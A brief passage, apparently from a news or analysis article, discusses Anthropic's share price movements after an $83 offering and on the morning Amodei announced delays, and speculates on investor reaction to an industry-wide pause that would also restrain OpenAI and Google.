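Anthropic's shares fell below their $83 offer price within days of the sale, but were trading at $98.85, up about 8%, on the morning of 30 November, when Amodei announced the delays. One morning's trading can't show that investors would accept a long pause. Investors would have less reason to object to a rule that also held back OpenAI and Google, because Anthropic would not lose its position to either company.
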